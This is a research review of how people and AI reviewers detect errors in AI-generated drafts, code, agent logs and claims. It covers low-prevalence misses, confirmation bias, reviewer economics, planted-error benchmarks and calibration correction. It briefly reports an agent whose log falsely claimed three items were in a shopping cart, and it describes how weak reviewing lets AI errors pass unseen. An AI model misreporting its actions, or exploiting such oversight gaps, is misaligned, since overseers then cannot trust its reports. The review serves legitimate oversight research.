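Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, after three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and many learned that they had approved faulty code. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Participants were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could be due to practice.

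In the second comparison, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Their explanation resembles Deese's reinforcement hypothesis about vigilance.

Fading alertness does not explain these results very well. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that half of the session fixed 39% of the silent defects. If alertness had merely faded, the rate should have dropped back to about 39%, not to 9%. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

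People report becoming less careful after a run of good results. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that once the AI is clearly doing a good job, "I become mindless". Another started checking properly again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

### Long records of an agent's actions

AI agents that browse the web usually log their actions, with screenshots, so that users can check them. These logs are tedious to read, and the important mistakes in them can be small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

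In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent answered incorrectly in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, it did not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed the estimate. One participant also believed an incorrect log entry that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

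In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the log. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that listed the task's requirements, each marked with a tick, question mark or cross, and the agent's assumptions. It linked both to highlighted parts of the log. Participants judged four answers with the original log and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

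| Display | Wrong answers caught, of 24 | Correct answers rejected, of 24 | Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 13 | 2 | 3.6 |
| New display | 13 | 0 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but did so faster with the new one, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. They were also more confident with the new display when they accepted a wrong answer, but the size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 such cases with each display.

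The ticks may be the cause, because the researchers filled in the requirements from the agent's own account, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. But they changed several features of the display at once, including the highlighted passages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each change.

### Answers that are right most of the time

More time and outside sources do not always help reviewers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each of two possible answers was right, revised their estimates after seeing the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised them again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that the model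 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants got 73–74% of the questions right. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them also had a list of research questions the model had written to help them check its answer, but did no better than the rest. Experts who looked at the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

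Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less when the model was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI must be correct.

That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and searching exposes 30% of its wrong answers. If a search finds no error, the probability that the answer is right rises to 81%. But searches that expose an error should lower confidence by much more, so average confidence in wrong answers should have fallen, yet it rose. Participants may have given too much weight to anything that agreed with the model, which is how Recchia and colleagues interpret the result. The model may also have tended to go wrong on questions where the online sources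 were misleading.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suspect that people answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows a fifth of the answers and the model gets 75% of the others right, together they score 80%, even though nobody has examined the model's reasoning. A reviewer who works this way catches an error only when they already know the right answer. People who got a factual question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, which fits this explanation, but harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

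Everyone in the main experiment received the same description of the model and saw the same share of wrong answers, so it cannot show whether people would have checked differently if they had expected more or fewer errors.

### Error rates in the recent experiments

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than in many real drafts. It produced defective code in two thirds of the programming tasks and gave wrong answers in half of the final trials with agent logs and to a quarter of Recchia's questions. In the investment memos, by comparison, the automated check marked fewer than 2% of claims as contradicted by the filings. If the low-prevalence effect carries over from image search, people will miss a larger share of the errors in a nearly clean draft than they did in these experiments. On the other hand, little depended on the participants' answers, and one of Dissanayake's participants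 said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

None of these recent experiments tested reviewers on versions of the same long AI draft with different numbers of errors. Such a test would work best if every version shared a core set of errors and some versions had extra ones. Researchers could then compare recall on the shared errors alone, so that a few unusually hard errors could not distort the results as they may have in Ahr's experiment. Reviewers would also need to see several drafts at the same error density, because it takes time to learn how often the AI is wrong.

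### The cost of paying people to check

Reviewers may also check less because checking is rarely worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary produced with the help of AI, describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that keeping reviewers vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. When errors are rare, reviewers must be paid much more to keep checking work that is almost always correct. An organisation might then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. These conclusions come from an economic model, not from observations of reviewers.

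A simplified calculation, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own, shows how the cost of getting reviewers to check can rise as faulty drafts become rarer. Suppose that checking a draft takes $10 of effort and catches 80% of faulty drafts. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checked, and cannot fine them, but pays a bonus whenever a draft causes no trouble. If 10% of drafts are faulty, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $125 to make the effort worthwhile. If 1% are faulty, the bonus has to be at least $1,250, and the employer pays it on nearly every draft because so few are faulty.

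The result changes if the reviewer gets the bonus only for catching a faulty draft. The bonus must still be $125 or $1,250, but the employer pays it on only 8% or 0.8% of drafts, so the average cost is $10 per draft in both cases. However, this gives reviewers a reason to report anything doubtful, so somebody has to confirm that each reported error is real. A reviewer who might wait months for a single large bonus also may not think it worth the trouble.

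Bastani and Cachon also argue that organisations benefit when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If a reviewer knows that nearly all the errors in an AI's reports are in the tables, they can check every table against its source and read the prose quickly. If the same number of errors were scattered unpredictably, the reviewer would have to check the whole report.

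## AI models as reviewers

AI models can also review outputs, and they are easier to study than people because an experimenter can set the error rate, tell the reviewer what it is and log every check. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages*, the study of AI-reviewed financial drafts described earlier, used this approach to test a mathematical model of how much checking is worthwhile.

### How much checking is worthwhile

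The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer finds it within *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − e<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>,

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. With *κ* = 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding it within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The formula comes from Bernard Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. It assumes that the reviewer looks steadily and has no idea where the error is.

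Suppose that a share *q* of drafts contain an error, that fixing an error takes *R* minutes, and that an error which gets through costs *c* minutes later. The average cost per draft is then *V* + *q*[*s*(*V*)*R* + (1 − *s*(*V*))*c*]. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later trouble, so the best checking time is

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*<sub>0</sub>), where *q*<sub>0</sub> = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

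If *q* is below *q*<sub>0</sub>, checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 10 hours, which makes *q*<sub>0</sub> about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to these values.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Recall | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
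| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens the optimal checking time by 11.5 minutes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. Recall falls from 97% to 15% as errors become rarer, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and requires no more evidence before reporting an error. The share of drafts released with an error stays at 0.85%. A more accurate drafter therefore makes the work faster but not more reliable, unless it is so accurate that nobody needs to check it.

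When more than about 8.5% of drafts contain an error, underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33 minutes overall, once the time lost to the extra errors is counted. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes.

The best checking time followed a logarithm under the assumed search curve but not under the other curves Lijo tried. Even with those curves, reviewers who trusted the drafter too much never caught more errors as a result. The model also allows at most one error per draft, so it addresses how often drafts contain an error rather than the density of errors within a draft.

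### A reviewer told the wrong error rate

In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short draft briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Each draft had either no errors or one planted wrong figure, such as one from the wrong quarter. The prompt gave the amounts of time described earlier, which made a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

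When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always did. A partial check would have been slightly better at the low rates. At 5%, a single lookup would have taken about 23 minutes per draft, including the expected penalty for missed errors, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none.

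Lijo then had the model review the same 40 drafts, 12 of them (30%) faulty, under different instructions. When the prompt gave the share of faulty drafts as 3% instead of 30%, the reviewer looked up seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it looked up none. A wrong figure remained in nine of the briefs (22.5%), compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate, so recall fell from 100% to 25%.

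Every one of these misses occurred because the reviewer didn't look up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. In image-search terms, the false error rate changed the quitting threshold but not the criterion. Most of the misses in Dissanayake's programming experiment had a similar cause.

Adding a warning to the prompt did not help much. In a third set of 40 reviews, the prompt again included the 3% figure but added that claims about the drafter's record should be treated as unverified. In 26 of these reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code reviewers by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information, rather than warning about it, restored detection. If this holds more widely, it is safer to tell an AI reviewer how reliable the drafter is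 only when the figure is known to be right.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the prompt. A reviewer that does the prompt's arithmetic is following instructions, so the results do not show how an AI reviewer behaves when nobody has stated the costs, and they are not direct evidence about people. They also do not show recall at low error rates, because the truthful reviews included no faulty drafts at 2% and only one at 5%.

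Lijo had also planned to test the reviewer on natural errors, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.1% of such drafts are faulty. At these costs, a full check is worthwhile only if at least 4.5% are faulty, so the review could have been skipped.

### Errors in the middle of a document

An error's placement also affects whether some AI reviewers detect it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, about four in each. They compared how well nine models found errors in the beginning, middle and end of the documents.

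Six of the nine models did worst in the middle, and seven did best at the end. Qwen3-14B, one of the strongest, scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end. GPT-3.5-turbo, however, did best in the middle. He et al. do not name the measure behind these scores, which are much lower than the models' overall results, so the order of the three parts is more informative than the size of the gaps.

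The pattern differs from the one in Fregnan's code review experiment, where people found fewer defects in the last file than in the first. A person may run short of time or patience before the end, while a language model receives the whole text at once. He et al. suggest that models keep referring back to the beginning to interpret the document, and that the end has an advantage because it is closest to where they start writing their answer, but they did not test this explanation. The three parts also contained different errors, so some of the gap may come from the type of error.

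The tested models are old or small, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, all released between 2023 and mid-2025. The position comparison leaves out GPT-4o, the strongest model in the main test. Whether the best models of late 2026 have the same weakness is unknown.

GPT-4o's high recall in the main test came with many false alarms. It found 79% of simple errors, such as impossible dates, and 57% of errors that took reasoning to detect, such as a total that did not match its parts. Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents found 61% of the simple errors and 44% of those that took reasoning. But about 84% of the errors the students reported were real, compared with 28–39% of GPT-4o's.

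### Planted errors in scientific papers

Newer models do better, at least on scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one found 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reports on clean copies were clearly false.

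Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error might slightly misquote a value from another paper, while a blatant one might reverse that paper's conclusion. The table gives average recall, excluding two systems that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
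| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

An error's type affects detection at least as much as its severity. In astrophysics, the reviewers caught a smaller share of blatant citation errors than of subtle errors of any other type. The "general" row dips because its subtle errors were typos and repeated words, which are easier to spot than its "clear" errors, such as a method that does not match the results.

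AI reviewers missed many citation errors partly because they did not open the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded them but never did in the astrophysics test. With detailed instructions, it caught 27% of the citation errors there. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues that always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47%. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had learned more of that field's literature in training.

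Claude Code did much more checking when its instructions were detailed. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and wrote no multi-line programs to check them. Given detailed instructions on what to check and how, the same model with the same tools found 61%, and it wrote and ran 21 such programs to check the papers' numbers and mathematics. Harris and Perfetti's proofreaders likewise found more errors when they knew that finding errors was the priority.

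A second benchmark found similar overall recall but a different order of difficulty among error types. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including economics and genomics. The best combination, the OpenAIReview system running on GPT-5.5, found 72% of them. It caught 85% of errors in experimental design or interpretation and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. Some of the misses may not be real, because when one of the researchers audited 40 of the planted errors, 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

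OpenAIReview, which Nguyen and colleagues also run as a public website, goes through a paper one passage at a time, comparing each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The same model, GPT-5.5, found 60% of the errors when asked to review the whole paper in a single request. OpenAIReview found more, and most of the gain was in claims, reasoning and experiments, where spotting an error may require remembering something from several pages earlier.

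Reviewing a document in sections can also produce more false alarms. When He and colleagues gave their models one section of a financial document at a time, average recall rose from 28% to 38%, but the share of error reports that were correct fell from 37% to 15%. OpenAIReview's running summary may avoid part of this problem by supplying context, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in their test with planted errors.

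Different models miss partly different errors. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran inside OpenAIReview found 83% of the errors, compared with 72% for the best one alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

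### Missing information

AI reviewers are particularly poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues, whose audit of AI-written clinical notes is discussed above, built 500 pairs of notes to test this. One note in each pair was correct. The other omitted a fact from the consultation or contained added or altered information. An AI judge scored both notes against the transcript, and the researchers measured how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half.

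Eight versions of the judge scored 79–94% on added or altered content but only 50–63% on omissions, when guessing would score 50% on either. They did worst when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. Omissions are harder to detect because the note contains no false statement for the judge to compare with the transcript. This may also explain the omissions that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

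In practice, a judge sees a single note, with no correct version to compare it with. The table shows how often four versions flagged notes with an omission and notes without one, along with the *d′* calculated from those two rates.

| What the judge does | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the note is supported by the transcript | 10% | 9% | 0.0 |
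| Also checks that the note is complete | 40% | 32% | 0.2 |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then checks each one in separate steps | 25% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Does the same within a single prompt | 37% | 6% | 1.2 |

Asking the judge to check for completeness mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing. Listing the facts first made it better at distinguishing notes with omissions from complete ones, because it could check for each fact in turn instead of asking whether anything was missing. The last two methods had nearly equal sensitivity and differed mainly in criterion, or how readily they flagged a note. The better of them still missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission.

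The first two versions ran without step-by-step reasoning to keep costs low, so a judge that used it might do better. But the gap between omissions and other errors also appeared when Fox and colleagues used a second family of models.

### Limits on the number of comments

Some AI reviewers report only their most important findings, which caps recall just as stopping after a fixed number of findings does. A reviewer limited to ten comments can report at most 25% of the errors in a document with forty planted errors. If half of those comments concern style or flaws already in the original paper, recall of the planted errors is at most 12.5%.

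A limit on the number of findings makes recall fall as errors become more common, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. A person who stops reading after ten findings misses any later errors, whereas a system that reads everything and ranks its findings by seriousness omits the lowest-ranked ones, wherever they appear.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two systems that they describe as producing five to ten high-priority comments per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial product, found 26.5% of the planted errors in their benchmark, and coarse, an open-source system, found at most 21%. They suggest that the small number of comments explains the low recall.

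The explanation is plausible for Reviewer3 but weak for coarse. In the same researchers' test on conference papers, with both systems running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, coarse made about 18 comments per paper and found 21% of the planted errors, while OpenAIReview made about 13 and found 56%. Varying the limit itself would measure its effect directly, but Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

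### The number of errors per document

These benchmarks either have roughly the same number of errors in each document or do not compare recall across different error counts. Lijo planted at most one error per draft, Fox and colleagues one per note, Zubeldia and colleagues up to four per copy, and Song five per text.

The financial benchmark varies error density indirectly, because its documents differ greatly in length. The main set averages 4.2 errors in about 4,500 words. A separate set of 24 long documents averages 3.5 errors in about 71,500 words, so its error density is nearly twenty times lower. He and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported errors that are real). The best F1 for any model was about 60% on short research reports but 10–17% on the longest kinds of document, such as prospectuses.

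That drop is poor evidence that sparse errors are harder to find. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors and raises one false alarm per 1,000 words would have a precision of 36% in the main set and 3% in the long documents, so F1 would fall sharply even though recall had not changed. The long documents were also of different kinds, and some were too long for several of the models to read at once.

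Zubeldia and colleagues also tested whether a blatant error draws attention away from others in the same paper. The reviewers found 47% of errors when the most severe of the other errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The drop from 50% to 45% could easily be due to chance (95% interval for the change, −12 to +1 percentage points). Because almost every copy contained four errors, the comparison cannot show whether the reviewers would have found more errors if each had been the only one in its copy.

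Testing that would take twelve copies of each paper instead of three. Zubeldia and colleagues decided against it because testing just five papers this way would have cost about as much as their whole astrophysics benchmark, roughly $520 in model fees.

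## Measuring claim-level calibration when reviewers miss errors

AI developers also use reviewers' findings to measure how often a model is wrong and whether its confidence is justified. A model has good claim-level calibration if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Measuring this requires a true-or-false label for every claim. If the people or models labelling the claims miss errors, the model looks more accurate than it is.

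### Turning a long answer into a calibration score

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used a typical current method in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They asked five AI models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims, about 25 on average. For example, "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" contains five claims. Gemini excluded matters of opinion, compared every other claim with the Wikipedia article on the topic and labelled it correct or incorrect.

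Bouchard and colleagues mostly inferred a model's confidence in each claim from consistency, rather than asking the model to state it. They had the model answer the same prompt ten more times and used a second model to estimate how strongly each new answer supported the claim. The claim's confidence score is the average of these estimates, so a claim that recurs in nearly every answer scores close to 1.

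The last step is to group claims with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims labelled true. If a group's average confidence is 90% and 80% of its claims are labelled true, the gap is 10 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Few of the scoring methods that Bouchard and colleagues tested had an error below 10 points.

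Measured calibration depends on the accuracy of the labels. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano labelled the same 200 claims from a standard set of AI-written biographies. The students agreed with each other on 73.0% of the claims, and the model agreed with one student on 76.5% and the other on 77.0%. The model therefore seems about as good a labeller as a student, but that is not a high standard, because two students who each mislabelled 16% of claims at random would agree about 73% of the time.

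OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar figure, 75%, for how often people agreed with OpenAI's AI grader on claims it had extracted from ChatGPT's answers. In the same test, the grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. Unless OpenAI picked unusually doubtful claims for the comparison, people disagreed with the grader far more often than the grader marked a claim wrong.

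Researchers can raise agreement between annotators by changing the labels. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of labelled claims, a "neutral" label caused most of the disagreements, so the researchers removed it and had every claim labelled again as correct or incorrect. The two remaining labels are easier to use, but they don't resolve the uncertainty about the doubtful claims.

### How missed errors hide overconfidence

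Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, each with 97% confidence, and 50 of them are false. The model is overconfident, because only 95% of its claims are true. Reviewers catch 30 of the false claims and flag no true ones. They therefore label 970 claims true, or 97%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it makes two thirds more errors than its confidence implies.

The same reviewers would make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident. The table shows the results their labels would give for such a model at four confidence levels. The last column assumes that the reviewers also reject 1% of the true claims.

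| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy, 60% recall | Measured accuracy, 60% recall and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 97% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| 99.5% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

At low confidence, missed errors distort the result more than false alarms do, and they can shift it by as much as the miscalibration researchers are trying to measure. Bouchard and colleagues tested models that got 65–79% of their claims right, according to the labels. If those were the true rates, labellers who caught 60% of errors would overstate accuracy by 8 to 14 points. At very high confidence, false alarms distort the result more, because nearly all the claims are true and even a few wrong rejections outnumber the real errors.

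The labels do further harm if developers train models on them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method for training models to match their confidence to the correctness of each claim. With the labels from the first example, such training would reward a model for stating 97% confidence in claims that are true 95% of the time.

Labellers' recall may also vary with the model's confidence. A labeller who can see that the model is 99% sure of a claim has less reason to look it up. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewer looked up fewer figures when the prompt understated the error rate. Hiding the confidence scores from labellers avoids this problem.

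### Correcting the measured error rate

If the labellers' recall and false-alarm rate are known, a simple formula recovers the true error rate. Let *e* be the share of claims that are false, *r* the labellers' recall and *f* their false-alarm rate. They report a share *r* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones, so the measured error rate *m* is

*m* = *re* + *f*(1 − *e*).

Solving for *e* gives

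*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. In the first example, *m* is 3%, *r* is 60% and *f* is zero, so the formula gives the correct error rate of 5%.

The formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate *f* when errors are rare. With the same measured rate of 3% and recall of 60%, the estimate falls from 5% when *f* is zero to 3.4% when it is 1% and 1.7% when it is 2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one item in 1,000 is a real violation. A labeller with 90% recall who wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless items will overstate the rate by 90%.

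A recent medical study shows how misses and false alarms can offset each other. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 heart-medicine questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines. It flagged 606 claims, but a manual audit found that only 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. A doctor also reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how they chose the 100, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274.

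On these figures, the checker flagged about 4.1% of claims, and the true error rate was about 4.9%. The two rates are close only because 322 unfounded flags offset most of the roughly 450 missed errors. The checker's recall was about 39%. The similar totals don't help measure calibration, because the unfounded flags and missed errors could fall at different confidence levels. The true rate is also uncertain because it rests on only five errors found among the accepted claims. The 95% interval for missed errors runs from 95 to 963, which puts the true error rate between 2.5% and 8.4%.

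Correcting an error rate only for false alarms leaves out missed errors, but checking the flagged claims is much less work than checking all the accepted ones. In *Factored Verification* (2023), researchers inspected about a hundred claims that GPT-4 had checked. They agreed with it every time it accepted a claim but only 66% of the time when it rejected one, so they put the true error rate at two thirds of the reported rate. But they wrote that they would probably have missed many of the subtle errors without GPT-4's criticisms. They had no such criticisms to help them find errors in the claims it accepted, so their agreement with those acceptances is weak evidence that it missed nothing.

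The formula is little help when the checker reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in conversations with customer-service agents, and in one case reported no defects. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong if recall is known. If a checker with 20% recall reports no errors in 1,000 independent claims, a true error rate above 1.5% is unlikely. With perfect recall, the limit would be 0.3%.

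The correction also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same across the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it uses figures from 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct an AI judge's verdicts on 65,704. If recall depends on error density, the assumption fails whenever the hand-labelled sample has a different density from the rest.

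### Comparing two models

Suppose one model makes 100 errors per 1,000 claims and another makes 20. Reviewers catch 86% of the first model's errors and 71% of the second's, with no false alarms. They report 86 errors for the first model and about 14 for the second, so the second appears to make about a sixth as many errors as the first, when it actually makes a fifth as many. The two recall rates are only illustrative and come from Ahr's proofreaders, who were looking for typing errors at different densities.

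Correcting both models' error counts with the same average recall rate leaves the sixfold gap in place, because it scales both counts equally. The correction needs a separate reviewer recall rate for each model, which developers could estimate by planting known errors in that model's outputs.

The bias can also make the better model's advantage look too small. This happens if reviewers find a smaller share of the errors in the worse model's answers, perhaps because they stop after a fixed number of findings. False alarms also shrink the measured gap. If the reviewers in the example also reject 0.5% of true claims, they report about 90 errors for the first model and 19 for the second, a ratio of 4.7.

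*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each condition separately and then examines how much uncertainty remains. In three comparisons, the measured rates differed by 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If each rate could be off by five points, only the 17-point difference was certain to keep the same direction.

Published error rates seldom come with the information needed for such a correction. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

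### Checking claim by claim

Asking reviewers to judge one claim at a time should raise recall, because they cannot skip a page. But they can still approve a claim without opening its source, and if nearly every claim is true, the work resembles a search for rare targets. Most of the available evidence is about whether reviewers agree with each other, not how many errors they find.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether 120 summaries were faithful to their sources. Some annotators gave each summary an overall score. Others judged it clause by clause, and the score was the share of clauses they accepted. With the clause-by-clause method, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

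This is good evidence that clause-by-clause scores are more consistent, but it provides little evidence about recall. Annotators who all miss the same error agree perfectly, and an average of many yes-or-no judgements varies less than one overall impression even if the individual judgements are no better. The overall scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different annotators.

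In a second test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses and asked annotators to judge them along with 50 unaltered ones. The annotators were right 93% of the time, and 92% when the relevant source passages were highlighted. People can evidently judge single clauses well when half of them are wrong. But the test had no comparison group reading whole summaries, and errors in real drafts are usually much rarer.

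To save work, Krishna and colleagues suggest judging a random half of the clauses, which ranked summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them. They warn that this may work less well when summaries have very few errors. A reviewer who checks half the claims in a report with one error has a 50% chance of not seeing it, so the method is better suited to estimating a model's average error rate over many reports.

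Translation researchers have more evidence on which errors people mark. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had bilingual speakers highlight the errors in English-to-German translations, label each one minor or major, and then give an overall score. A second group used an established method that also requires a category for each error. Kocmi and colleagues compared both groups' annotations with an earlier, independent set by experts on the same translations.

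The two groups marked only 29% and 32% of the passages that the earlier experts had marked, even though an overlap of a single character counted as a match. The experts had also marked most of what the two groups marked. The groups may have overlooked the expert-marked passages they left unmarked or considered them acceptable, since many of the errors were minor ones in grammar or style.

Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Annotators using the simpler method marked only 56% of these obvious errors, while those using the established method marked 76%. Yet the first group scored the damaged version below the original more often, 86% of the time compared with 78%. Some of them apparently noticed a problem and lowered the score without highlighting the words. Counting highlighted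 errors therefore understates what people notice, as does counting the errors in referees' reports.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they check a document section by section. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers annotated chatbot answers to medical questions this way. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of them, one annotator had marked no error but another annotator or an AI judge had. On average, annotators had marked about a sixth of the sections in which the experts confirmed an error. That figure may exaggerate how much the annotators missed, because the experts saw the comments on each suspected error, which may have made them more likely to find one. The experts' judgments also varied: when two of them reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

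Rechecks of human labels also suggest that people miss errors when they judge single claims. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, an AI system that splits an answer into claims and checks each one with web searches. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. If those were typical, about a fifth of the human labels were wrong, though this includes true claims labelled false as well as missed errors. OpenAI rechecked its own grader and found that it tended to identify more real errors than people did, which is more specific evidence that people miss errors.

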